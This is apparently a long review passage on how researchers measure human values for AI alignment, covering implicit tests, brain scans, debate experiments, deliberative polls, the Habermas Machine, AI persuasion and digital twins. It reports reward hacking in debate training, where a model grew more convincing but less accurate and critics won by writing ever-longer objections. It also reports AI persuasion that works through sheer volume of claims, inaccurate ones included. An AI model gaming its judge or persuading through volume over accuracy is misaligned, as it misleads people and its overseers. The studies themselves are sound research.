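People can learn which detergent they like by trying several, but Fischhoff and Barnato (2019) point out in *Value Awareness* that nobody can practise having a terminal illness. They cite studies in which the default text on a form changed the instructions patients gave for their own end-of-life care, and in which a doctor's wording changed whether patients chose life support or comfort care.

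*Recognizing difficult trade-offs* surveyed about 800 patients of family doctors. Their median importance rating was 10 out of 10 both for living as long as possible and for suffering as little as possible. The two ratings were only weakly related, and some ratings had little connection with the treatment a patient wanted. The paper concludes that patients didn't recognise the conflict. But rating both at 10 isn't contradictory, since a person can want a long life and a comfortable one equally strongly. These patients lacked, or at least didn't report, a rate at which they would trade one for the other.

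### Instruments that do not ask for reasons

If people's explanations are unreliable, a researcher might try to measure the value more directly. The most widely used tool for this is the implicit association test, which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. The nurse sorts words as quickly as she can with two keys. In one round, she presses one key for words about patients and pleasant words, and the other for words about paperwork and unpleasant words. The next round reverses the pairings. If she is faster in the first round, the researcher infers that she associates patients with good things.

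The test seems to address both reasons that people can't see and attitudes they won't admit. Its main weakness is low reliability. When people take it twice, their scores typically correlate at about 0.5, well below the correlation for the questionnaires in the previous section. This means that a nurse who scores one standard deviation above average still has about a 1 in 6 chance of being below average in whatever the test measures (assuming scores follow a bell curve). Researchers can average out this error across a large group, but they can't safely draw conclusions about one nurse from her score. It's also unclear how much an association reflects her own values, since she could easily have picked it up from the society around her.

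Brain scans measure responses that people don't have to put into words. Functional magnetic resonance imaging tracks blood oxygen, a rough sign of which brain regions are active. Activity in some regions behind the forehead rises with the amount people say they would pay for an item. Berns and colleagues asked participants to put prices on their beliefs and also scanned their brains. Regions that other studies had linked to retrieving rules were more active for statements that participants refused to sell. This is weak evidence that people apply a rule to such statements instead of weighing costs and benefits, because each of these regions is also active in many other tasks.

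Researchers also can't use a scan to overrule what the nurse says or does, because their only evidence that a brain region tracks value is that its activity matched people's choices and ratings in earlier studies. Repeated scans don't agree closely either. In 2020, Maxwell Elliott and colleagues pooled studies of common scanning tasks and found an average reliability of about 0.4.

Experience sampling is less ambitious and probably more useful for feelings. The nurse's phone buzzes at random moments for a few weeks, and each time she records what is happening and how she feels about it. These entries might include her unease at the bedside even if she would have forgotten it before an interview. *Morality in Everyday Life* (Hofmann et al., 2014) used the method with 1,252 adults and found that religious and non-religious people reported doing moral and immoral things about equally often,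 which a questionnaire about principles might not have suggested.

Diary entries are still self-reports, so a nurse who hides her favourites from an interviewer will probably also leave them out of her phone diary. The entries also can't show what caused a feeling, only what it coincided with. If she is often uneasy during ward rounds, it could be because of the patients, the consultant or the early hour. The diary may be most useful as a source of scenes for an experiment with contrasting cases, which can separate these causes.

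### Telling discovery from construction

None of these instruments can show whether a value existed before the researcher asked about it. Fischhoff and Barnato note that the field has no accepted standard for showing that an interview has deepened a patient's understanding rather than just biased it, so designers of decision aids may prefer to leave patients to work things out alone.

An experimenter could get some way towards a standard by recording choices before anyone mentions values. On a group of hospital wards, it might work like this:

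1. For two months, nurses bid for shifts and tasks that they then have to do. Some tasks give them more time with patients, and others pay more.
2. The experimenter assigns the nurses at random to three groups. Nurses in the "pride" group describe a shift they were proud of, and those in the "regret" group describe one they would never want to repeat. An interviewer who hasn't seen the bids helps each of them turn the account into a one-sentence rule for choosing. The "late" group has no interview yet.
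3. All the nurses bid for another two months, and then the late group has its interviews.

To test whether the two interview wordings lead nurses to the same rule, the experimenter compares nurses who made similar choices in the first two months. Suppose that among those who mostly chose time with patients, 80% of the pride group and 78% of the regret group end up with a rule about patients. The wording then made little difference. If the figures are 80% and 45%, the wording determined the rule for at least 35% of these nurses. Matching on earlier choices matters because the two groups can have the same overall percentages even if the interviews led some nurses to rules that did not fit their earlier choices.

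Next, someone who has never met the nurse uses her rule to guess her earlier bids. Suppose it gets 72% of them right, while a randomly chosen colleague's rule gets 60%. Only the 12-point difference is specific to her, since a rule that everyone likes can do quite well just because most nurses make similar choices.

The possible results would mean different things:

| Do the two routes agree? | Does the rule fit earlier choices? | Does it fit later choices? | Most likely explanation |
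|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The interview discovered a value she already acted on |
| No | No | Yes | The interview constructed a value, which she then adopted |
| Yes | No | Yes | Both interviews changed her mind in the same direction |
| Yes | No | No | She gave an ideal, or the answer nurses are expected to give |
| No | No | No | She made up an answer and forgot about it |

The earlier choices are the most important part of the design, because stating a value can lead a person to adopt it. People tend to like an option more once they have chosen it, as *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* notes, and they may even come to prefer an option they only think they chose. *The right face at the wrong place* lists possible causes, including false memories and a wish to be consistent. A nurse who has told an interviewer that patients come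 first may bid for more time with patients to live up to that statement. The late group helps to measure this effect. If the other two groups' bids move towards patients after the interviews and the late group's bids don't, the interviews caused the change.

The nurse might also remember her bids and describe a value that fits them. The experimenter can make this harder by recording many small choices and testing the rule mainly on pairs of tasks that differ in ways the nurse is unlikely to have noticed.

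A value can exist before researchers measure it, and show up in both ratings and choices, but still depend on which other options were available when the person learned it. In the learning experiment in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, people learned what various options were worth, then rated them and chose between them. The ratings and choices agreed in many respects. But people gave different ratings to options with the same objective value, depending on how each compared with the others in the set where they learned about it.

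Construction isn't necessarily a failure. A nurse whose interview helps her realise that she has been neglecting her own health may change her bids, and the design would classify this as a change of mind. If both interviews lead nurses to the same realisation, insight is a more plausible explanation than bias, because bias caused by wording should vary with the wording. But two interviewers who share a prejudice could produce the same pattern. Which changes count as improvements is a question for experiments on values that people form through argument.

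### Whether there is anything to find

The AI safety researcher Alexey Turchin thinks that "human values" are useful descriptions of what people do, not real objects in their heads, so the search for them rests on a mistake. He compares them to a mountain with several summits, which we can call one mountain or three depending on how closely we look. No further fact about the rock would settle the number. Similarly, one psychological theory might divide the nurse's mind into a conscious and an unconscious part, and another into three parts. An AI system could learn a consistent set of values under either theory, so consistency wouldn't show which set was hers.

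Turchin also argues that values predict behaviour poorly. He cites a 1973 experiment in which theology students on their way to give a sermon passed a man lying in their path. About 63% of those with time to spare stopped to help, compared with about 10% of those in a hurry. The students presumably had similar values, so the difference came from the situation. He also cites psychologists' estimate that neither personality nor past behaviour has a correlation above about 0.3 with what someone will do in a new situation.

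This evidence is weaker than it looks. A student who hurries past may value both helping and keeping his promise to an audience, and the experiment put these values in conflict without measuring either. The figure of 0.3 applies to single acts, and averaging over many acts would raise it, as it did with the nurse's evenings on the ward. Something can also be worth measuring without being an object in the brain, as household discount rates are.

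His point about descriptions is harder to answer. Several descriptions can fit a person's everyday behaviour equally well but differ on situations she has never faced. If none of them is the true one, more data from everyday life won't help an AI system choose which to follow when it can change her life in ways nobody has tried.

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, agrees that human values are contradictory, changeable, easy to manipulate and only partly defined. In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he proposes looking for what he calls partial preferences. People form these when they consider what to do, by imagining a small piece of the world and judging one version of it better than another. For example, someone going to the cinema may picture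 the evening with and without a friend and prefer to invite the friend. Her preference leaves out almost everything else in the world and doesn't imply a general rule about friends or films. But she did make the comparison, so there was a fact about what she preferred at that moment, even if she would lie about it.

His project is to identify these internal models and then combine the preferences in them into a single utility function. By default, he adds up preferences about the world, but combines preferences about what sort of person to be so that none is sacrificed too much. The person's views about her own preferences can override these defaults. If the nurse dreads her manager but wishes she didn't, the wish can reduce the weight of the dread.

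Partial preferences can form a cycle when they are combined. *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* gives the example of someone who thinks that Australia's cities get nicer as you go clockwise along the coast. Each city is then better than the one before, all the way round to the start, and no set of numbers can represent that. The procedure for combining preferences needs a way to break such cycles, and different ways will give different answers.

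Armstrong accepts this. He wants an adequate result rather than the uniquely correct one, and says that if small changes to the procedure would cause a disaster, something is wrong with the whole approach. He is also wary of having people reflect until their values are consistent, because those values might first drift far from where they started.

Turchin replies that the small models may not exist in advance either. He says he has no picture of the choice between tea and coffee until someone asks which he wants. He might then imagine a large coffee and a small tea, or the reverse, depending on how the question is worded. Armstrong answers that Turchin would still have tastes, a general wish for pleasure and views about how to make such choices, and that these should usually determine which drink he chooses.

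This is convincing for tea but less so for the ventilator, where the nurse has no relevant tastes and her general wishes for long life and comfort conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the related problem that some values may not be comparable on a single scale. If so, a procedure designed to always reach an answer would attribute to the nurse a trade-off she doesn't have.

Part of the disagreement is factual, and the experiment with the bids could test it. If nurses' rules usually fit their earlier choices however the interviewer words the question, Armstrong's pieces are stable enough to build on, at least for shifts and tasks. If the rules depend mostly on the wording, an AI system would be combining the effects of its own questions. The experiment would not test Armstrong's claim about where preferences are located, because nobody can yet read a person's internal models directly. Turchin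 worries that an AI system might need dangerous abilities to read them, such as very detailed brain scanning, before it had learned which uses of those abilities people would object to.

### Studying innate drives

A few researchers would rather start with the parts of human motivation that don't depend on how a question is worded. Steven Byrnes, in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), divides the brain into a part that learns almost everything during life and a part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that supplies innate drives such as hunger and the social instincts. He proposes working out how the social instincts operate in enough detail that engineers could consider building something similar into an AI.

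In *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2018), Gopal Sarma, Nick Hay and Adam Safron are more cautious. Because many published results in psychology have been hard to repeat, they call for an organised effort to identify the findings about the brain that matter most for understanding human values, and to replicate them before anyone designs an AI system around them. This order seems sensible, given how poorly repeated brain scans agree.

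Such work could help with the identification problem. If neuroscientists knew which signals the brain treats as rewarding, they could rule out some of the explanations that fit a person's behaviour equally well. For instance, they might find that when the nurse decides to accept a shift, she shows a fear response to her manager's voice and no sign that she expects anything pleasant. They would still have to assume that they had labelled the signals correctly, as with the poker player whose thoughts an observer could read.

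But drives leave most questions about values open. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, which proposes defining human values by the moral intuitions that evolution gave us, concedes that these intuitions rank only some outcomes. They clearly settle whether AI should kill everyone, and they favour fairness and condemn incest. They give little or no guidance on matters far from anything our ancestors faced, and a great many utility functions are compatible with them.

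The same drive can also lead to different values. A need for approval might make one nurse devote herself to her patients and another give in to her manager, depending on whose approval she learned to want. A complete description of the drive would not show which value a nurse had developed or whether she wants to keep it. People often spend years trying to resist a drive they understand well.

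## Experiments on what people would value after reflection

A nurse who resists her need for approval has already judged which of her motives should count. With more information or time she might judge differently, and some researchers think an AI system should follow that later judgement. Experiments can give people arguments and time to think, and record how their judgements change, but they end long before people have finished reflecting.

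### Two targets that nobody can observe

The term "reflective equilibrium" comes from the philosopher John Rawls. A person reaches it by comparing her general principles with her judgements about particular cases, and revising whichever she is less sure of until they fit together. Suppose a nurse believes that every patient deserves equal time, but also that she was right to sit for an hour with a dying man. She could decide that she was wrong to stay so long, or change the principle to equal time for equal need. Two nurses might resolve the conflict differently, and so might the same nurse on two different days.

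In Irving and Askell's version of the idea, people also have all the knowledge in the world and unlimited time to think. In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version for humanity as a whole, called coherent extrapolated volition. It is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. An AI system would predict these wishes and act on them where they agree.

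No experimenter can meet those conditions, but she can move people a short way towards them. She can then check whether their judgements change less and less as they go on thinking, and whether people who reflect in different ways reach the same judgements. If the changes stay large or people reach different judgements depending on how they reflect, the question of what a person would value after reflection may have no single answer.

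Many people seem comfortable with the idea of AI guided by reflection. In a survey of 1,000 Americans about powerful AI systems that might exist within a decade, the least popular option was to let the company that made the system choose its instructions. Participants generally preferred options that involved reflection, and the most popular was for the AI to think through many possible outcomes and do what it believed best for society. But the best outcome for society is hard to object to in the abstract, and participants had not seen what such a system would conclude about, say, abortion. A stricter survey would show people conclusions they disliked and ask whether they still wanted the AI to follow them.

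### Debates with people in every role

Irving and Askell propose debate as a way to get at people's reasoned judgements. Two AI systems defend different answers to a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. In one of their examples, the question is where the judge should go on holiday. One debater suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The other replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the first has no answer. The judge learns something relevant to her choice that she might never have thought of.

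The debaters are trained only to win, in the hope that the best way to win is to give true, useful answers, because an opponent will expose anything else. This depends on the judge being willing to drop a prejudice once a debater points it out. A judge who enjoys hearing the prejudice confirmed will reward debaters who confirm it. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell suspect that debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and makes things worse below it, and they say that nobody knows which side people are on.

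AI systems in 2019 could not hold such debates, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as the debaters too. For a given task and judge, the experiment would test whether the winning strategy is honest. If honest debaters beat only a few amateur liars, that would prove little, since practised liars might do better. Debaters would have to train, and the experimenter would keep the ones who win most often. Even then, there might be a better dishonest strategy that no debater had found.

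They list nine requirements for a good task, of which the last two are optional, and describe two candidates:

| Requirement | Single-pixel debate | Expert debate |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenter knows the true answer | Yes | Approximately, if experts agree |
| A false answer is plausible | Yes | Yes, to a layperson |
| The debaters know more than the judge | Yes | Yes |
| A full proof would not fit into the debate | Yes | Depends on the question |
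| The judge can check some facts | One pixel from each side | Short quotations from permitted pages |
| Liars don't give themselves away by their manner | No | Partly, if judges read transcripts |
| There are enough questions and people | Yes | Experts are scarce and expensive |
| The task tests a known bias | No | Possible with the right topic |
| The task is realistic | No | Yes |

In single-pixel debate, both debaters can see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge can't. One debater tells the truth about it and the other lies. They draw rectangles and make claims about what is inside them. At the end, each reveals one pixel, and these pixels are the only evidence that cannot be a lie. In one example, the liar says that part of a dog's floppy ear is a cat's pointed ear sticking out from behind some bricks. The honest debater replies that a particular rectangle would then contain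 an edge. That rectangle is all one colour, and the liar resigns.

The honest player won most of the informal games, but a judge can ruin the test by giving each side 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because human liars find this hard and an AI system might not.

In an expert debate, two specialists argue before a layperson, who judges which of them is honest. Irving and Askell tried this with a question in theoretical computer science, and the layperson picked the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding, so didn't correct it. Irving and Askell fixed this in a second debate by letting the judge ask questions throughout.

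The first requirement is the hardest to meet. Researchers want to use debate on questions with no answer key, but without one they can't tell whether it worked. Irving and Askell suggest starting with factual questions and moving gradually towards questions about values. They also suggest testing debate on questions where part of the answer is known. For instance, an experimenter may not know which job applicant is best, but most people agree that the choice should not depend on whether the name on the CV sounds white or African American. If a few rounds of argument remove this racial bias, debate has improved the judgement in at least one respect.

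The honest side may also lose its advantage in debates about values, because two people who disagree about a question such as assisted dying are usually both sincere. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that a debater who sincerely believes a wrong answer can defend it as well as an opponent defends the right one.

### What debates have shown so far

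*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes early experiments on debate, which gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates about a text did not make judges more accurate. In later experiments, debate made judges more accurate than a single adviser did when the debaters could read a source text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, debate was not consistently better than asking judges directly.

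Carro and colleagues then tested 507 people on obscure scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. They arranged for about half the participants in each condition to start with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims in three turns of up to 100 words. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after. In another group, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, right or wrong, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

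This is encouraging, but the percentages imply only about 92 judges in the debate group, and a final score of 53 out of 92 is compatible with a true accuracy between about 47% and 67%, a range that includes guessing. The debate group also started 10 points below the adviser group, which left it more room to improve. The paper's result on combining judgements is useful for designing such experiments. Voting among people who had each read the debate gave 62.5% accuracy, or 65.3% when confident judges counted for more. Letting groups discuss the debate afterwards did not raise accuracy further.

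In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19 assessed factual claims with 70.1% accuracy after debates about them. Such topics are closer to values than mirror life is, because political loyalties affect what people believe about them.

An honest debater can lose to one who uses rhetorical tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026), 369 people judged debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a trick such as needless jargon or extra length. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (plausible range about 3 to 14). The study kept only debates in which the trick had already swayed at least one AI judge, so an average debater's tricks would probably work less well. Participants who correctly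 identified the side using a trick were less likely to choose it (48% against 63%), but only 30% identified it.

None of these experiments trained the debaters to win, the condition Irving and Askell stressed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) did, with a weaker AI model in place of the human judge. One model learned both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. When it was rewarded for convincing the judge without a critic, its solutions eventually became more convincing but less accurate. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when there was a critic.

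But in early runs without a word limit, the critic won nearly every time by writing longer and longer objections. The winning strategy under those rules was therefore not honest, and a limit of up to 150 words was enough to fix this. Nobody knows what limits a human judge would need on a moral question, where a good answer may have to be long. The problem may also get worse as debaters become more capable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites Engels and colleagues (2025), who found that debate did better than the other oversight methods they tested, but that every method, including debate, failed more often as the supervised system became stronger.

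### Deliberative polls and the Habermas Machine

Political scientists have long studied what people think after discussion. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by James Fishkin, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small moderated groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. The second set of answers estimates what the public would think if everyone had the same opportunity to learn about and discuss the issues.

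In 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 registered American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five major issues, and gave the same surveys to a control group that stayed at home. The deliberators' policy views became much less polarised, and about a year later they voted differently from the control group. This is unusually good evidence that deliberation has lasting effects, though their votes could have changed because they became more interested in politics, even if the opinions they formed that weekend didn't last.

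The control group shows that the weekend changed people's minds, but not which part of it did. Because all the participants had the same briefing materials, the poll also can't show whether a different but equally fair set would have led them to different conclusions.

Deliberative polls take up a great deal of participants' time and are hard to run with very large groups, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, note. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is an attempt to do something similar in about 15 minutes per question. It works like this:

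1. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the winners.
4. Members rank these statements and write criticisms of the top one.
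5. The system drafts new statements that take the criticisms into account, and members vote again.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the system with 5,734 participants. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators just over 56% of the time, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), where indifference would give 50%. Groups were less divided after the process than before it, but there was no such effect when people only read each other's opinions. The first statements represented majorities and minorities in proportion to their size, but the revised ones gave minorities extra weight.

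People may become less divided without reflecting more. The system selects statements it predicts people will endorse, so it may find a compromise or only wording vague enough for both sides to accept. The political theorist Volpe, whom *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites, objects that aiming for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it. Participants also never talk to each other directly, as *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out, so nobody has to answer an opponent's question.

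In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in an online chat about a divisive political issue an AI assistant that suggested better ways to phrase messages. Their partners rated the conversation more highly and both sides became more willing to let opponents speak, but their views on policy stayed the same. The convergence in the Habermas Machine trials therefore probably came from more than politeness. To find out whether participants in those trials had changed their views after reflection, researchers could survey them again months later and ask them to apply the agreed statement to a new case.

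### Changing the order of the arguments

If people are moving towards a settled view about values, the order in which they hear the same arguments should not change where they end up. Experiments can test this even though these debates have no set of correct answers to check against.

Suppose a hospital is considering whether to let relatives stay in the room while staff try to restart a patient's heart. An experimenter gives nurses five arguments for the policy and five against, and randomly assigns which set each nurse reads first. If 70% of those who read the arguments in favour first endorse the policy, compared with 40% of those who read the arguments against first, the estimated effect of order is 30 percentage points. With 100 nurses in each group, the true effect is probably between 17 and 43 points.

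The experimenter then continues with further rounds. Nurses reread the arguments in the opposite order, hear replies to them, and add arguments of their own. A month later they vote again, along with a third group that has read nothing. Three possible results are:

| Arguments for came first | Arguments against came first | No arguments | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 55% | 45% | Both routes led to the same new view |
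| 68% | 42% | 45% | Order still determines the answer for many nurses |
| 46% | 45% | 45% | The arguments have worn off |

Without the third group, the first and last rows would look equally good. Showing that a gap has closed also takes far more people than showing that it exists. To be confident that the remaining gap is under 5 points, the experimenter would need about 770 nurses in each group, even if the two groups' results were identical.

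The gap can also be zero when the order affects individual nurses. If 30% of nurses side with whatever they read first and another 30% with whatever they read last, the two groups will give the same percentages, even though the order decided most nurses' answers. The experimenter can detect this by giving each nurse several issues, varying the order of the arguments, and checking whether she tends to side with the arguments she reads first or last.

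Existing studies cover only parts of this design, and they disagree. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2015 that the order in which people saw trolley dilemmas affected professional philosophers' judgements as much as other academics'. Making participants wait and consider other ways of describing the case did not reduce the effect. This gives some reason to doubt that reflection improves judgements, at least in the few minutes that an experiment can impose.

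Other researchers found no effect of order. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), people gave similar moral judgements in all 25 scenarios whether they answered detailed questions about the situation before or after judging it. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), people read a language model's objections to their judgements about two dilemmas, and the order of the dilemmas did not significantly affect how often they reversed those judgements. But both studies varied only the order of questions or cases, not the arguments.

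The detective debates come closer. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. This large gap may not come from speaking order. There were only four stories, each with a fixed order, so the comparison is between two stories and two others, and the second pair may just have been harder. Carro and colleagues avoided the problem by having both sides write at the same time and then swapping their arguments within each debate. They cite earlier evidence that judges favour whoever speaks second, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found.

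Passing the order test is not enough either, because a person who ignores every argument will pass it. Training can also improve a language model's result on this test while making its judgement worse in another way. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that swapping the options reversed a model's verdict in 14.3% of pairs of ambiguous moral scenarios before the model was trained on moral argument, and in 6.6% afterwards. But the model also became more likely to accept the user's framing of a problem, from 5.2% to 7.5% of the time.

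### Reasons and pressure

A skilled persuader who supplied the arguments in these experiments could bring people to the same conclusion by every route. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 online conversations. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more, even though the debaters had voted on which issues to use and had researched them in advance. AI also raised donations to a charity by about 21p out of a possible £1, compared with 7p for professional fundraisers.

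Most of AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per reply, while the human debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Persuasion was closely related to the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and less closely to the number of accurate ones. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

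This matters for every method in this section that uses AI to help people reflect. People may approve of a value because the AI made it sound convincing, as with the stories in Moral Graph Elicitation. A designer would then see the same high agreement and satisfaction as after successful reflection.

When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Experimenters who wait before measuring attitudes will therefore avoid mistaking most of these changes for considered values. But waiting alone can't show whether reasons or pressure changed someone's attitude, because people forget good reasons too, and a small part of AI's effect lasted.

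Changing the content of the arguments is more informative. If people are responding to reasons, they should be less persuaded when the experimenter replaces sound arguments with unsound ones of equal length and fluency. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants would probably do badly on this test, since accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal persuasion. An experimenter studying a pure question of value has no false claims to insert, but can insert arguments that don't support their conclusion.

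She can also have the same persuader argue both sides. Say that half of a control group endorses the hospital's policy. If the persuader can raise this to 64% or lower it to 36%, depending on its instructions, the result reflects the persuader more than the policy. If it can raise support to 70% but lower it only to 47%, the case for the policy may be stronger, or the persuader might be better at arguing for it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* indicates that a model's own views affect how well it argues. Using several persuaders with different views would help separate the two explanations.

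Stopping to think can change a person's answer, whatever they think about. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) controls for this in language models by comparing models that considered what was at stake before acting with models that did a non-moral task of the same length. The moral deliberation moved the models' choices further towards their own earlier judgement than the other task did. A human version would give some nurses a crossword or a budgeting exercise in place of the arguments, and it would take the same amount of time.

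Other people can also exert pressure. When Carro and colleagues had copies of one language model discuss their verdicts in panels of three, copies in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for copies in the majority. Minority copies that were right changed their answer more often than those that were wrong. People may not behave the same way, but the result is a reason to collect everyone's answer privately before and after any discussion.

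Asking people why they changed their minds is probably the weakest check. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) sorts such explanations into types, including moral conviction and lived experience. This can show whether a nurse mentions her colleagues' opinions, but not whether those opinions influenced her, for the same reason that the shoppers in the stocking experiment could not report the effect of position. It would be more useful to tell her exactly how the persuader worked, including the large number of claims and which of them were false, and see whether she keeps her new view.

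Even a careful experimenter could classify some good changes of mind as the result of pressure. For example, a nurse who has opposed letting relatives stay during treatment may change her mind after watching a woman hold her husband's hand while the team works on him. This could look like pressure because the nurse was upset and heard no argument, and because someone who wanted to manipulate her might have chosen the same scene. But she also learned something about the policy from watching it that she hadn't learned from arguments.

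## Language models as stand-ins for human subjects

Few researchers can recruit the nurses needed, about 770 per group, to show that the order of arguments no longer matters, and no nurse would answer thousands of questions about her own trade-offs. Some researchers therefore propose questioning a language model instead. They put a record of what a person has said or chosen into the model's prompt, or train the model further on that record, and then instruct the model to answer new questions as that person would. They call a simulation of one person a digital twin.

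### Scoring a digital twin

To test a twin, researchers compare its answers with the person's own answers to questions outside the record. They can't expect a perfect match, because people don't always repeat their own answers. So they ask the person the same questions again a few weeks later, and divide the twin's accuracy by her consistency:

normalised accuracy = share of her answers that the twin matches ÷ share of her answers that she repeats

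If the twin matches 68% of the nurse's answers and she repeats 80% of them two weeks later, the twin scores 0.68/0.80 = 0.85.

Park, Zou and colleagues reported this score for 1,052 Americans in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewer asked each person about their life and opinions for about two hours, and a language model then imitated that person with the full transcript in its prompt. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, the model matched 69% of participants' answers. Participants repeated 81% of their own answers when asked again, so the score was 0.69/0.81, or 0.85. When the prompt contained only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology, the score was 0.71.

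A program can score well without any information about the nurse, so the twin's score of 0.85 is less impressive than it sounds. If the most common answer to each question matches hers 60% of the time, a program that always gives that answer scores 0.75. The nurse's own consistency is 20 points above this program's accuracy, and the twin's accuracy is only 8 points above it, so the twin closes 40% of the gap.

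A 2026 revision of the study, which used a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, allows the same calculation. The most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, the interview-based twins 69.4%, and participants' own earlier answers 79.5%, so the twins covered half the distance between the most common answer and participants' own earlier answers. Adding participants' answers to other survey questions raised accuracy to 72.8%, or two-thirds of the distance. Demographic facts alone gave 60.4%, barely better than the most common answer.

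The score can also exceed 1. If the nurse gives her settled answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time, two of her answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A twin that always gives the settled answer will match her 90% of the time and score 1.10 (0.9 / 0.82).

Some of the accuracy also has little to do with values. Park and colleagues found that the interviews directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten, and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. If a participant mentions being a full-time student, for example, the model can infer that she has no supervisor at work. (Three of the researchers later co-founded a company that develops such simulations, though they had designed the study and collected the data before then.)

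### Telling people apart

A harder test is whether twins capture the differences between people. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used twins built from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. In an earlier test, these twins had a normalised accuracy of 0.88. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics from privacy to hiring by algorithm, and compared their answers with their twins':

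| Information in the prompt | Average accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Two sets of twins can be equally accurate but differ in how well they rank people. Suppose two nurses rate the importance of tradition at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins that answer 3 and 3 are wrong by one point each, and so are twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair shows which nurse values tradition more. The long record helped somewhat in ranking people, though a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the variation in their answers. The record made almost no difference to accuracy once the prompt contained demographic facts.

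Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how the same twins can score well on one test and badly on another. They split each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. For the original test of the twins, they calculated that simply predicting the average answer to each question would reach 92.6% of people's retest accuracy, compared with the twins' 89.0%.

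When people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, 61% of the variation in their deviations was stable rather than noise. Most of this stable part was specific to the question. For example, a nurse might care unusually strongly about visiting hours but otherwise give typical answers. A person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of these specific differences, while the twins recovered about 10%. Training the models further on human answers made the twins worse at this. In one dataset, the twins' answers then varied almost as much as people's, but the variation matched the right people less often.

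The twins contained some information about individuals, since most of the association disappeared when Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the predictions to other participants. They also recovered about a quarter of the specific differences on ten questions about support for policies, compared with less than 1% on the remaining questions. The twins built on Claude Opus 5.5 from interviews and surveys seem better still, agreeing with their own person more often (73%) than with a simulation that had no information about anyone (64%). The newer model may explain part of this, as may records that are more closely related to the questions. Twins are probably most accurate on questions similar to ones the person has already answered, but researchers need them least for those questions.

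Twins were also more likely than the people they imitated to say that others are fair and can be trusted, and they were less worried about technology. They were less accurate on questions where one answer sounded more socially acceptable. A researcher who relied on them would get a flattering picture of human values. One possible cause is post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes tests on a benchmark, Psych-201, in which post-training made models from several families behave less like people.

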